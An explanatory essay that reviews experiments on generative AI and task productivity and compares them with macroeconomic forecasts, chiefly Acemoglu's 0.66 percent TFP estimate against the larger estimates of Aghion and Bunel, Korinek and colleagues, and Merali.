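# Do AI productivity experiments imply economy-wide growth?

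## What the experiments measured

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code or images on request. OpenAI released the best-known example, ChatGPT, in November 2022. Since 2023 researchers have published experiments that compare people doing the same work with and without such software. The best-known results range from 14 percent more output per hour in customer support to 56 percent less time on a programming exercise. Whether a whole economy grows faster as a result is a separate question, and economists' answers differ by a factor of ten or more. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, used some of these results to forecast that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. Others put different numbers into nearly the same formula and get far more.

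Most of the experiments measured how fast, and sometimes how well, people did one *task*, meaning one kind of work within a job, such as kneading dough, serving customers or answering emailed orders in a bakery. These measures are narrower than labor productivity or total factor productivity (TFP). *Labor productivity* is output per hour worked. If the bakers work a total of 80 hours a week and make 1,600 loaves, their labor productivity is 20 loaves per hour. If the owner buys a second oven and the same 80 hours yield 2,000 loaves, labor productivity rises by 25 percent. *TFP* is output relative to labor and capital combined, so it rises by less than 25 percent, because the bakery is also using more equipment. If the bakers had reached 2,000 loaves with the old oven by organizing their work better, TFP would have risen by the full 25 percent.

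### Four early studies

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. The AI tool ran on a version of GPT, the family of language models behind ChatGPT. It monitored each conversation and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. The main outcome was the number of problems an agent resolved per hour.

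This was a staggered rollout, not a randomized trial. The company switched the tool on for different agents at different times, mostly in the fall of 2020 and the following winter, and managers chose who went to training when. The researchers compared the change in an agent's output after the tool arrived with the change over the same months among agents who did not have it. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups' output would otherwise have changed in parallel. There is some reason to doubt that, since the agents who eventually got the tool were resolving 2.0 problems an hour beforehand, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it. The estimated gain was 23.9 percent when the researchers adjusted only for month and location, and 15.2 percent when they also compared each agent with his or her own past and allowed for growing experience. The company did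 randomize a pilot of about 50 workers, but the researchers had no record of who was in its control group, so they could only compare the 22 treated workers with everyone else. The effects were of a similar size, which is mildly reassuring.

In their original working paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported an average gain of 14 percent, and 34 percent for novices. They revised the average to 15 percent in the version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025. Agents in the bottom fifth by prior skill resolved 36 percent more problems per hour, while those in the top fifth resolved no more than before, and their resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly. The vendor had trained the tool to favor the habits of top performers, which suggests that it passed those habits on to everyone else. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with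 more than six months' experience and no tool. When the software went down, agents who had used it still did better than they had before it was introduced. The researchers all held university posts, though the AI vendor gave them access to the data.

Noy and Zhang ran a randomized experiment, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. In early 2023 they recruited 453 college-educated professionals online, including marketers, grant writers and managers, and gave each two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The other half signed up for a document editor, which few of them went on to use, so that both groups had the inconvenience of signing up for a tool. On the second task, the control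 group took 27 minutes on average, and the ChatGPT group took 11 minutes (40 percent) less. Graders from the same occupations, who did not know which group had written each text, rated the ChatGPT group's work 18 percent higher.

Participants mostly submitted what ChatGPT wrote. A third of the treatment group reported submitting the first draft unchanged, and those who edited spent about three minutes on it, with no visible effect on their grades. The 40 percent effect therefore reflects, in good part, how well the assignments suited ChatGPT. They called for clear, generic prose and didn't require precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. Noy and Zhang expected the direct effect in real jobs to be somewhat smaller. However, a fifth of the treatment group never used ChatGPT and some of the control group did, so the measured difference understates the effect of using it. Neither author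 worked for an AI company, and MIT News lists university and foundation grants as the funding.

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest effect. It tested GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests lines of code as a programmer types. Two of its four authors worked at GitHub, one at Microsoft Research (Microsoft owns GitHub) and one at MIT. In May and June 2022 they hired 95 freelance programmers to write a toy web server in JavaScript as fast as they could. A random 45 had Copilot, then running on OpenAI's Codex model, and the other 50 could search the web as usual. Pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the control group 161, so the Copilot group took 55.8 percent less time. The 95 percent confidence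 interval, roughly the range of true effects consistent with the data, runs from 21 to 89 percent.

Peng and colleagues assessed the quality of the code only with a suite of twelve automatic tests. They suggest that their result would have a notable effect on economic growth if it extended to all Americans in computer and mathematical occupations, who earned about $465 billion in 2021, or around 2 percent of GDP. But few of those people spend the working week writing small, fully specified programs from a template, as the participants did.

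The fourth study, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 working paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, tested how GPT-4 affected the work of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Six of the nine authors held university posts, three worked at the firm, and none worked for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4. The consultants were randomly assigned to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short lesson in prompting. On 18 tasks for an imaginary shoe company, such as proposing a new product and drafting its press release, those with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more tasks, took 25.1 percent less time and received quality scores about 40 percent higher than those without it.

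On a separate task, by contrast, consultants did worse with AI. The researchers had built a business case that required comparing interview notes with a spreadsheet, and they expected GPT-4 to get it wrong. About 84 percent of consultants without AI found the right answer, compared with 60 and 70 percent in the two AI groups, an average drop of 19 percentage points. Later accounts, including Yao's *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), often report this as "19 percent less likely", but the relative fall is nearly a quarter. The "jagged frontier" of the title is the uneven boundary between what a model can and can't do. Two tasks that look equally hard to a consultant can lie on opposite sides of it, with no warning of which is which.

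### Putting the results in one unit

Some of these figures are cuts in time per task and others are gains in output per hour, and the two are easy to confuse. If the time for a task falls by a share *c*, output per hour rises by 1/(1 − *c*) − 1. For example, someone who needs 40 percent less time per press release writes about 67 percent more of them in an hour.

| Study | Work | Time per unit of output | Output per hour |
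|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, working paper | Support chats | −12% | **+14%** |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, published version | Support chats | −13% | **+15%** |
| Dell’Acqua and colleagues, 18 tasks | Consulting | **−25%** | +34% |
| Noy and Zhang | Short business writing | **−40%** | +67% |
| Peng and colleagues | One JavaScript program | **−56%** | +126% |

The figures in bold are in the unit the researchers used. The usual summary, "14 to 56 percent", therefore mixes output per hour with time saved. The range is 12 to 56 percent less time, or 14 to 126 percent more output per hour. Peng and colleagues confuse the two measures when they write of a "55.8% increase in productivity", since their completion times imply an increase more than twice as large. The time column is the relevant one for estimating what AI saves an employer, because the wage cost of a task falls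 with the hours it takes.

The conversion works best when a person does one thing at a time, but support agents often handle several chats at once. With the tool, their average chat became only 8.5 percent shorter, but they handled 15 percent more chats per hour, partly because they could overlap them. Timing individual chats would have captured little more than half the gain. The table also omits quality, which improved for Noy and Zhang's writers.

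### What later trials found

The tools in these four studies date from 2020 to 2023 and are now outdated. They suggested text or code, and a person decided what to do with it. By 2025 programmers had *agents*, programs that open files, write and run code, read the error messages and try again by themselves. Agents may well change working time by a different amount, and possibly in a different way.

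The first generation of coding tools also produced gains in ordinary workplaces, though smaller ones than Peng and colleagues' exercise suggested. In three field experiments at large firms, Cui and colleagues found that developers with an AI assistant completed more tasks. Quispe and Xu (2026) put the average gain at 26 percent in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, and Yao notes that less experienced developers gained the most. If hours stayed the same, completing 26 percent more tasks means spending about 21 percent less time on each.

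A later experiment found that AI slowed people down. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit research group that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected AI to save them time, and afterwards they still believed it had. The sample was small, and the developers knew their code unusually well, which leaves an assistant less to add. The gap between perceived and measured time may be the more durable finding, because so much of the other evidence on AI and productivity consists of people's own estimates.

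METR (2026) reported a follow-up trial that began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers, more than 800 tasks and the AI agents available at the time. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18 percent *less* time with AI, and the 47 new developers took 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals include zero, with the one for returning developers ranging from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more.

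METR does not trust these estimates, for reasons that matter for every future trial of this kind. Developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Among those who did join, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided issues that would take him two hours with AI but twenty without it. The trial therefore missed many of the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI. Task times were also hard to measure because developers worked on something else while an agent ran. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimate and larger than in early 2025. Its reasoning about the direction is sound, but it does not establish how much larger the speedup is.

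Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, pooled 14 studies of programmers' productivity from 2022 to 2025. They express effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between the groups divided by the spread among individuals, so that they can combine studies that measured minutes with studies that counted code changes. The pooled effect is 0.33, which is modest by convention. It varies widely by setting, from 0.73 in laboratory experiments to 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. The last two are indistinguishable from zero, partly because there were only three company studies and four open-source ones. Still, the studies with a lower risk of bias also had smaller effects (0.08 against 0.50), though that difference could be chance.

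Maier and colleagues also found that the pooled effect did not grow as they added newer studies, and suggest that the model's raw ability may not drive the gains. The evidence is too weak to support this, because a running average of old and new studies moves slowly even when the newest tools are much better, and few studies published by the end of 2025 can have tested agents.

Task-level studies in general show a smaller drop from laboratory to workplace. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts typical gains at 20 to 60 percent in controlled studies and 15 to 30 percent in most workplace experiments, with outliers on both sides. Results vary even within one occupation. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, where AI improved interactions with customers but not the resolution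 of their problems, and disrupted the best agents' workflow. The 15 percent gain also came from customer service, at a firm with long technical chats. Yao summarizes a three-month experiment in which patent lawyers wrote better drafts with AI. On a later task without AI, only the senior lawyers did better than colleagues who had never had the tool.

Randomized evidence on agents is still thin, and METR's compromised follow-up experiment is the most direct attempt covered here. Quispe and Xu, who both have ties to GitHub, followed 5,346 programmers on that site around the month in which each first visibly used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent. The number of programming languages a person worked in rose by 2.5 that month, from an average of 0.9. The study was observational, and Quispe and Xu acknowledge that the causation could run the other way, since a programmer who has just decided to build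 something in an unfamiliar language has a good reason to install an agent. But the finding points to work that people would not have attempted at all without an agent, which experiments that time fixed tasks cannot measure. Some of METR's developers also said that they now chose different tasks because they had agents.

### What such designs cannot show

Experiments assign the tool, whereas people and firms in the economy choose whether to use it, and those who choose it may gain more or less than the average participant. Noy and Zhang surveyed their participants again two months after the experiment. Of those offered ChatGPT in the experiment, whether or not they took it up, 42 percent reported using it at work in the past week, against 27 percent of the control group. More than half of the group offered ChatGPT therefore did not report using it at work that week, although the group had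 saved an average of 11 minutes on a half-hour task. Among the non-users surveyed after two weeks, about a third said that it was not useful in their job, mostly because it lacked information about their company or customers. Another third did not know of it or had no account, and the rest could not use it at work. Adoption has risen a great deal since then, and surveys now ask workers how many hours AI saves them, but an experiment with assigned tools cannot measure those savings.

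A trial cannot measure AI's effects on prices and staffing because it compares people who have the tool with people who don't, and anything that affects both groups equally cancels out. If AI makes press releases cheaper, for example, the price falls for writers in both groups. Noy and Zhang point out that demand for programming might expand enormously as it gets cheaper, while demand for advertising might not, in which case firms would need fewer people to write it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues state that their study is not designed to assess aggregate employment or wages. They could not observe pay, total demand for labor or whom the company hired next.

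Total output is even further from what the experiments measured. In the bakery example, if email takes 5 of the bakers' 80 hours a week and AI cuts the time for answering emailed orders by 40 percent, they save 2 hours, or 2.5 percent of their working time. That time raises total output only if the bakers spend it baking and someone buys the extra loaves. If the owner shortens the shifts instead, labor productivity rises but output does not. Faster replies might also win customers from the bakery across the street. An experiment comparing the two shops would then show a gain, even though the town bought no more bread.

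## The case for small gains: Acemoglu's calculation

By early 2024, several forecasters expected AI to greatly speed up economic growth. Goldman Sachs had predicted that AI would raise global GDP by 7 percent and American productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years. The McKinsey Global Institute thought that AI and other automation could add 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points to annual GDP growth in advanced economies. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) examined whether such large effects were plausible and concluded that AI would raise TFP by no more than 0.66 percent in total over ten years, or less than 0.07 percent a year. His first draft, quoted by Marginal Revolution (2024), gave 0.71 percent. The final version appeared in *Economic Policy* in 2025.

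Acemoglu's argument is mostly arithmetic. If AI raises productivity by making particular tasks cheaper, the economy-wide gain depends on those tasks' share of the economy and how much cheaper they get. Anyone who predicts a large gain should therefore be able to say where the savings come from. Acemoglu admits that his inputs are uncertain and some are speculative, but he finds it hard to reach a very large number from the evidence available when he wrote.

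### Hulten's theorem

The arithmetic rests on *Hulten's theorem*, named after the economist Charles Hulten. For small changes in an efficient economy, the aggregate productivity gain is the sum of the gains in individual tasks, each weighted by the task's share of GDP:

**TFP gain ≈ sum over all tasks of (task's share of GDP × cost saving in that task)**

The *cost saving* is how much less a task costs to perform with AI. In the bakery, faster replies to emailed orders saved 2.5 percent of the bakers' time. If wages are 60 percent of the bakery's costs, leaving aside flour and other supplies, those costs fall by 1.5 percent for the same amount of bread. If the bakery makes up a thousandth of the town's economy, this saving adds 0.0015 percent to the town's TFP. The town's total gain is the sum of these contributions from all its businesses.

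This leaves out the way people rearrange their work when one task becomes cheaper. For example, the baker might encourage customers to email instead of phoning. The theorem leaves out such shifts because they add very little when the change in cost is small. Before AI, a sensible owner had already divided her hours so that the last hour on email was worth about as much as the last hour on the phone, because otherwise she would have moved time from one to the other. So shifting an hour between them gains almost nothing at first, and AI makes the shift worthwhile only to the extent that it has opened a gap between those two values.

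The extra gain is therefore roughly half the fall in cost multiplied by the increase in use. If a task becomes 10 percent cheaper and people do 10 percent more of it, they save 10 percent of what they used to spend on it, and the shift adds only another 0.5 percent. If the cost falls by 40 percent and use rises by 40 percent, the shift adds 8 percent, which is harder to ignore. The theorem can also fail for small changes if the economy is inefficient. Where a tax or a monopoly keeps some activity too small, moving work into it brings a further gain.

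### How he gets 0.66 percent

Acemoglu's calculation uses four numbers. The first is the share of work made up of *exposed tasks*, which AI could do or substantially speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them yet. He estimates this share from ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to rate how much of each task AI could perform. The ratings allow for expected improvements, including computer vision and software built on language models. Acemoglu averages them by occupation, weights each occupation by its share of American wages, and finds that 20 percent of work is exposed.

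He then asks how much of this work firms could profitably hand to AI within ten years. Svanberg and colleagues had estimated that for computer vision, software that interprets images, firms could profitably automate 23 percent of exposed tasks. For the rest, the system would cost more than it saved. Acemoglu applies their figure to all exposed tasks, so that AI affects 4.6 percent of work (0.20 × 0.23). In his calculation, 23 percent is the *adoption share*, the share of exposed work for which AI is actually used.

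The experiments come in at the third step. Acemoglu averages Noy and Zhang's 40 percent for business writing and the 14 percent that Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported for customer support, and gets a labor saving of 27 percent. But labor is only part of what a task costs. The *labor share*, the part of income or production cost that goes to workers, averages 53.5 percent when he gives more weight to the industries most exposed to AI. The total cost of an affected task therefore falls by 14.4 percent (0.27 × 0.535), and the whole calculation is:

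**0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent**

In Acemoglu's calculation, firms use AI in 4.6 percent of all work and save about a quarter of the labor there. The savings equal 1.2 percent of the country's wage bill, which is a little over half of the economy.

Acemoglu also tries adding the result from Peng and colleagues, whose programmers took 56 percent less time with AI. This brings the total to about 0.9 percent, though he doubts that gains so large apply broadly.

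### Easy and hard tasks

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 percent is probably too high, because the experiments tested work that AI learns easily. In an *easy-to-learn* task, it is clear what to do and there is an objective measure of success. Resetting a customer's password is an example, since the customer either can log in afterwards or can't. A *hard-to-learn* task, such as deciding whom to promote, depends heavily on context and has no such measure. AI has to learn these tasks mostly by imitating people who do them, and he expects it to save less.

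Acemoglu estimates that at most 73 percent of exposed tasks are easy, and assumes that AI saves a quarter as much on the hard ones. This lowers the average saving to 80 percent of what it was (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25), and the TFP gain from 0.66 to 0.53 percent. He calls these assumptions speculative, but even if AI saved nothing on hard tasks, the gain would still be 0.48 percent.

The distinction fits the experiments less well than Acemoglu suggests, because whether a task has a clear measure of success is evidently not a reliable guide to whether a given model can help with it. The press releases and delicate emails in Noy and Zhang's experiment had no objective measure of success, yet the time saving was among the largest anyone had found. In the Boston Consulting Group experiment, consultants did worse with GPT-4 on a business case that had a right answer.

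### From TFP to GDP

GDP can rise by more than TFP, because higher productivity makes new equipment more worthwhile and firms buy more of it. The growth in output per worker from this extra equipment is called *capital deepening*. If capital grows at the same rate as output, the usual rule is to divide the TFP gain by the labor share, which turns 0.66 percent into 1.1 or 1.2 percent.

Acemoglu estimates that AI would raise GDP by 0.93 to 1.16 percent over ten years in this case. If firms invest as heavily as they did in response to earlier automation, his upper bound rises to between 1.4 and 1.56 percent. He starts from the lower range because generative AI does not seem to require huge investments by the firms that use it. This reasoning leaves out spending by the companies that build the models, which has since become very large.

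These are the figures to compare with Goldman Sachs's 7 percent, which also refers to GDP. The gap between them is roughly five- to sevenfold, while the gap between 7 and 0.66 is more than tenfold. However, Acemoglu points out that GDP growth from extra investment does not make people better off to the same degree, because they have to consume less to pay for it.

### Which inputs matter

The experiments have little influence on the result. The table changes one or two of Acemoglu's inputs at a time and holds the others fixed.

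| Change | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66% |
| Convert the customer-support result to time saved | 0.64% |
| Add Peng and colleagues' result | about 0.9% |
| AI saves *all* the labor in the tasks where firms use it | 2.5% |
| Firms use AI for *every* exposed task | 2.9% |
| Both of the last two | 10.7% |

Even if AI did the affected tasks with no human labor, the gain would be only about 2.5 percent, because those tasks are 4.6 percent of the work and the wages firms pay for them equal about 2.5 percent of output. The calculation relies on a theorem about small changes, so it is less accurate for savings this large. If firms kept spending the same share of their budgets on these tasks as they became cheaper, and so did more of them, the gain would be about 3.6 percent. The same adjustment raises the original estimate only from 0.66 percent to 0.72 percent.

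A better experiment, or a better AI model in the same experiment, could not turn Acemoglu's forecast into Goldman Sachs's. If capital grows in step, 7 percent more GDP requires about 4 percent more TFP. In his formula, that would require firms to use AI for every exposed task and save 37 percent of the labor. That saving is larger than his 27 percent but not outlandish. The assumption that firms use AI wherever they could is more demanding. In MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator that compares his inputs with those of other economists, the economists also disagree most about how much work is exposed and how much of that is profitable to automate.

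Good evidence therefore matters most for the 23 percent figure, but the evidence for it is weak. The figure comes from a study of computer vision, which may be a poor guide to language models. A firm that wants software to inspect its products may need cameras, its own labeled images and engineers to fit the system to the production line, while an office worker can open a chatbot for help with a press release. Lower setup costs make more tasks worth automating, which suggests that 23 percent is too low for writing and programming. But some uses of language models also require expensive changes to a firm's software and procedures, and firms may take years to automate a task even when doing so is profitable.

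The 20 percent also depends on Acemoglu's threshold, which counts a task only if more than half of its activities are exposed to AI. If AI can do two fifths of the work of preparing an invoice, his total leaves out that saving. There may be a great many tasks like this, and omitting them lowers his estimate.

The 27 percent figure is flawed because it averages two different measures, time saved from Noy and Zhang and output per hour from Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Converting both to time saved gives an average of 26 percent, a difference that barely matters, as the table shows. A more serious question is whether results from writing press releases and answering support chats can represent a fifth of American work. The *International AI Safety Report* gives a range of 15 to 30 percent for most workplace experiments, which at least suggests that 27 percent was not unusually low for the tools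 of the time. Subtracting the price of the software, which neither experiment did, would lower the figure a little.

### What the calculation leaves out

Acemoglu lists four ways AI could raise productivity: taking over tasks, helping people with tasks they still do, improving tasks that machines already perform, and creating new tasks. His estimate includes the first two, which he doesn't try to separate because the exposure ratings don't distinguish between them. He leaves out improvements to existing automation, arguing that generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over. Eloundou and colleagues offer some support for this, since they found that the jobs most exposed to AI tend to be less exposed to robots.

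Acemoglu also leaves out faster scientific progress. He mentions that AI has helped predict the shapes of proteins and find new crystals, but thinks large-scale advances of this kind are unlikely to affect the economy within ten years. He offers little evidence for this judgment about timing.

Acemoglu considers new tasks the most important omission from his calculation. He includes the reorganization of production around AI in this category, and he thinks new tasks could raise productivity more than the channels he counts. However, he did not see AI researchers trying to create such tasks, and he expects some of them to be harmful, such as making deepfakes, designing manipulative advertising or attacking computer systems.

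Acemoglu uses a study of social media by Bursztyn and colleagues to show how harmful tasks could distort the statistics. People in the study were willing to pay to use Instagram and TikTok as long as others used them, but would have preferred that nobody did. Acemoglu infers that each user brings in about $53 of revenue a month while causing $19 of harm. If AI expanded such activities, he calculates, it could appear to raise GDP by 2 percent while making people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72 percent of their consumption. This is the most speculative part of his paper, as he acknowledges, but it shows why he would not count all GDP from new tasks as a gain.

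Acemoglu's figure of "no more than 0.66 percent" is an upper limit on how much AI adds to productivity by making existing tasks cheaper, given his estimates of how many tasks it affects. It does not cover other ways AI could affect productivity.

### Acemoglu's position in 2026

Acemoglu has kept close to his original numbers. In *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, a June interview for *Fortune*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports his estimate that AI will raise TFP by about 0.55 percent over the next decade. He expects about 5 percent of tasks to be profitably automated in the near term and GDP to be 1 to 1.5 percent higher. Acemoglu did not rule out large gains from automation, but said they are "not as easy as sometimes it's presumed". A machine has to be much cheaper or better than a person, because the cost of fitting it into a business can use up a modest advantage.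 He saw more promise in AI that lets people offer things they could not before, and compared it to podcasts, which he said greatly increased the demand for news.

In July he explained the 5 percent in an essay, *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, which the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026) published in translation. He had expected that by the end of the 2020s AI would be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks, which make up about 20 percent of the work in the American economy. Because electricity, computers and earlier computer vision had spread slowly, he thought firms would automate only about a quarter of that work within ten years.

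This differs from the paper in two ways. The paper took its figure of roughly a quarter from a study of which tasks were profitable to automate, whereas the essay's figure is a judgment about how fast technology spreads. Cheaper AI would make more tasks profitable to automate but might do little to speed its spread, so if both limits apply, the two fractions should be multiplied. The essay also describes the 5 percent as work in which AI replaces people. In the paper, it was the work in which firms use AI at all, and the labor they saved there was only 1.2 percent of the total, so a forecast that AI will replace 5 percent of human labor is about four times as large as the paper's estimate.

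Acemoglu acknowledges in the essay that models have since advanced much faster than he and many others expected. He has not raised his forecast, because he sees few easy-to-adopt applications that transform how firms produce things. His position is consistent, since better models can increase the share of tasks exposed to AI without changing how many tasks firms hand over to it. But his forecast now depends much more on slow adoption than on what AI can't do.

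His main example of slow adoption is speech recognition, which he has relied on since injuring both arms in 1997. Dragon NaturallySpeaking, the program he bought that year, was already close to 95 percent accurate, and he expected it to improve rapidly as computers got faster. But its maker was sold to a company that soon collapsed in a fraud scandal, and a later owner focused on hospitals and businesses instead of consumers. He says speech recognition on a personal computer is now only slightly better than it was in 2000, though the underlying technology has improved greatly. He adds that even a 1 percent error rate means checking every email, because one wrong word can reverse a sentence's meaning. The example shows that good technology can remain underused for decades, but it is one product with unusually bad luck. Electricity is a better precedent. New York and London had central power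 stations by 1881, yet only about half of factories and homes used electricity by the 1920s.

In October Acemoglu posted a series of questions about AI online, and the economist Joshua Gans replied. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026) records that Acemoglu agreed AI is "potentially very important and transformative", which is compatible with a small effect on productivity over ten years. He also suspected that AI models become more likely to malfunction as people demand more of them. If so, they will be slow to take over the harder tasks. Acemoglu's remedy, as Gans understands it, is to confine AI to safe uses. Gans objected that this would hold back experimentation and leave the rest of it to a few companies. Such limits would also keep the adoption share low through policy.

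## The case for large gains: other inputs and other channels

Most economists who expect larger gains keep Acemoglu's formula and change the numbers. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, got about ten times his result this way:

**0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068, or 6.8 percent more TFP over ten years**

They assume that 60 percent of work is exposed to AI, that firms can profitably use AI for half of it, and that AI saves 40 percent of the labor on that half. According to the MIT Stone Center's comparison, updated in November 2026, their inputs are larger than Acemoglu's by a factor of 3.0 for exposure, 2.2 for profitable use, 1.5 for the saving and 1.07 for the labor share. Exposure and profitable use together account for a factor of about 6.5, because AI affects 30 percent of all work instead of 4.6 percent. The saving per task, which the experiments measure, accounts for a factor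 of only 1.5.

The 60 percent is the weakest of these inputs. It comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who rated jobs by the abilities they require. Two studies that rated individual tasks put the exposed share at only 18.5 and 19.9 percent. Ability-based ratings apply to whole occupations, so they can count all of a teacher's hours as exposed even if AI helps only with lesson plans. But Acemoglu's 20 percent leaves out tasks that AI can do less than half of, so the best figure may lie between 20 and 60 percent.

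Aghion and Bunel have a better argument for 50 percent, which is that Acemoglu's 23 percent reflects prices when the estimate was made, so using it in a ten-year forecast assumes that AI won't get cheaper. Svanberg and colleagues, who produced the figure, also estimated how much it would rise as costs fell. Computing costs had been falling by about 22 percent a year, and at that rate the share would reach roughly 50 percent in ten years. If costs halved every year, it would reach 80 percent. But computing is only part of the cost of a new system, which also includes the wages of the engineers who install it, and those don't fall as fast. Cheaper computing also does little to answer Acemoglu's more recent argument about slow adoption.

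The 40 percent is the average of the results for programming, business writing and customer support. For customer support, Aghion and Bunel use a gain of 25 percent instead of 14, because the agents' gains grew over their first months with the tool. Like Acemoglu, they mix time saved with output per hour, which again makes little difference.

The gain ranges from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year across the input values they consider plausible. They also compare AI with earlier technologies. Labor productivity in Europe grew 1.3 points a year faster during the spread of electricity in the 1920s than before the First World War, and in the United States it grew 0.8 points faster during the computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. Accelerations of this size have happened before, but whether AI will produce one is disputed.

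### Scenarios to 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same formula over a shorter period. The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the company that makes Claude, published it in September. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the subject, though one of the paper's scenarios is close to Acemoglu's forecast, and Acemoglu commented on a draft.

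In their "substantial" scenario, AI affects 30 percent of the economy's tasks by the start of 2030. People and firms use it in 40 percent of the cases where such a task comes up, and the cost of each of those falls by 0.45 in logarithms, or 36 percent. With a labor share of 0.6, the calculation is:

**0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3.2 percent more TFP**

The model's exact solution is 2.9 percent, because the tasks that AI does not speed up slightly limit the total. New ideas from research raise it to 3.1 percent.

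| Forecast | Exposed work | Share where AI is used | Cost saving on labor | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% in ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 6.8% in ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 0.7% in six years |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | 3.1% in six years |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 13.4% in six years |

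GDP rises by much more than TFP does. It rises 1.6 percent in the modest scenario, 8.3 percent in the substantial one and 32.4 percent in the extreme one. Most of the difference is capital deepening. In the substantial scenario, AI does three quarters of the affected work by itself instead of helping a worker. The software that takes over these tasks needs computers to run on, so by 2030 the economy has 13.8 percent more capital than it would have without AI. Capital earns a little over 40 percent of income, so the extra capital adds about 5.4 points to GDP. TFP adds about 3 points, and higher unemployment subtracts about half a point. The usual rule of dividing the TFP gain by the labor share would give only about 5 percent, because it assumes that capital grows no faster than output.

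This requires some $16 trillion of investment. In the model, the capital stock is worth about three and a half years of GDP and must grow by 13.8 percent, which is nearly half a year's GDP. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more investment than past saving rates would imply. They justify this by pointing out that investors around the world finance computing capacity and that companies can build it in a year or two. If investors respond a third as strongly to higher returns, GDP rises by 6.4 percent instead of 8.3. If they supply unlimited capital at the old rate of return, it rises by 10 percent.

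The evidence for the saving per task is mixed. Korinek and colleagues start from a saving of 0.30 to 0.45 in logarithms in mid-2026, based on field trials and leading firms. The customer-support study, one of their sources, found 15 percent more output per hour, or only 0.14, while Noy and Zhang's writing experiment implies 0.51. The starting range is therefore reasonable, but the values for 2030 are assumptions. In the extreme scenario the saving reaches 0.80, so the same spending buys more than twice as much work.

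The assumptions about use are more demanding. Korinek and colleagues put AI's share of the economy's work in mid-2026 at about 1.4 percent. That share would have to grow more than eightfold in three and a half years to reach the substantial scenario, and more than twentyfold to reach the extreme one, in which GDP grows by 15.4 percent a year in 2030.

They attach no probabilities to the three scenarios and think none can be ruled out today. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an online version of the model, some economists who reviewed it considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others felt the modest one understates effects already visible in the data.

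### An estimate of 20 percent

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali 2025) forecasts that AI will raise American productivity by about 20 percent over ten years, thirty times Acemoglu's figure. The forecast builds on an experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, who did professional tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. Merali randomly gave each participant one of 13 language models or no AI. Base pay for each task was fixed, so base earnings per minute measured speed. They were 81 percent higher with AI. Each year of model progress cut task time by about 8 percent.

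Merali extends this trend by five years, to the middle of the decade, and gets a productivity gain of 175 percent. The forecast is then:

**0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 0.199, or about 20 percent**

The 1.751 is in the wrong unit because it is a productivity gain, while Acemoglu's formula uses a cost saving, which can never exceed 100 percent. A person who is 175 percent more productive does 2.75 times as much in an hour, so they need 36 percent of the time for the same work, a saving of 64 percent. With 0.64 in place of 1.751, the forecast falls from 20 percent to about 7 percent.

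That correction is a little too large, because people do more of a task when it becomes so much cheaper. If they keep spending the same share of their budgets on it, the right measure is the natural logarithm of 2.75, which is 1.01. The forecast is then about 11 percent.

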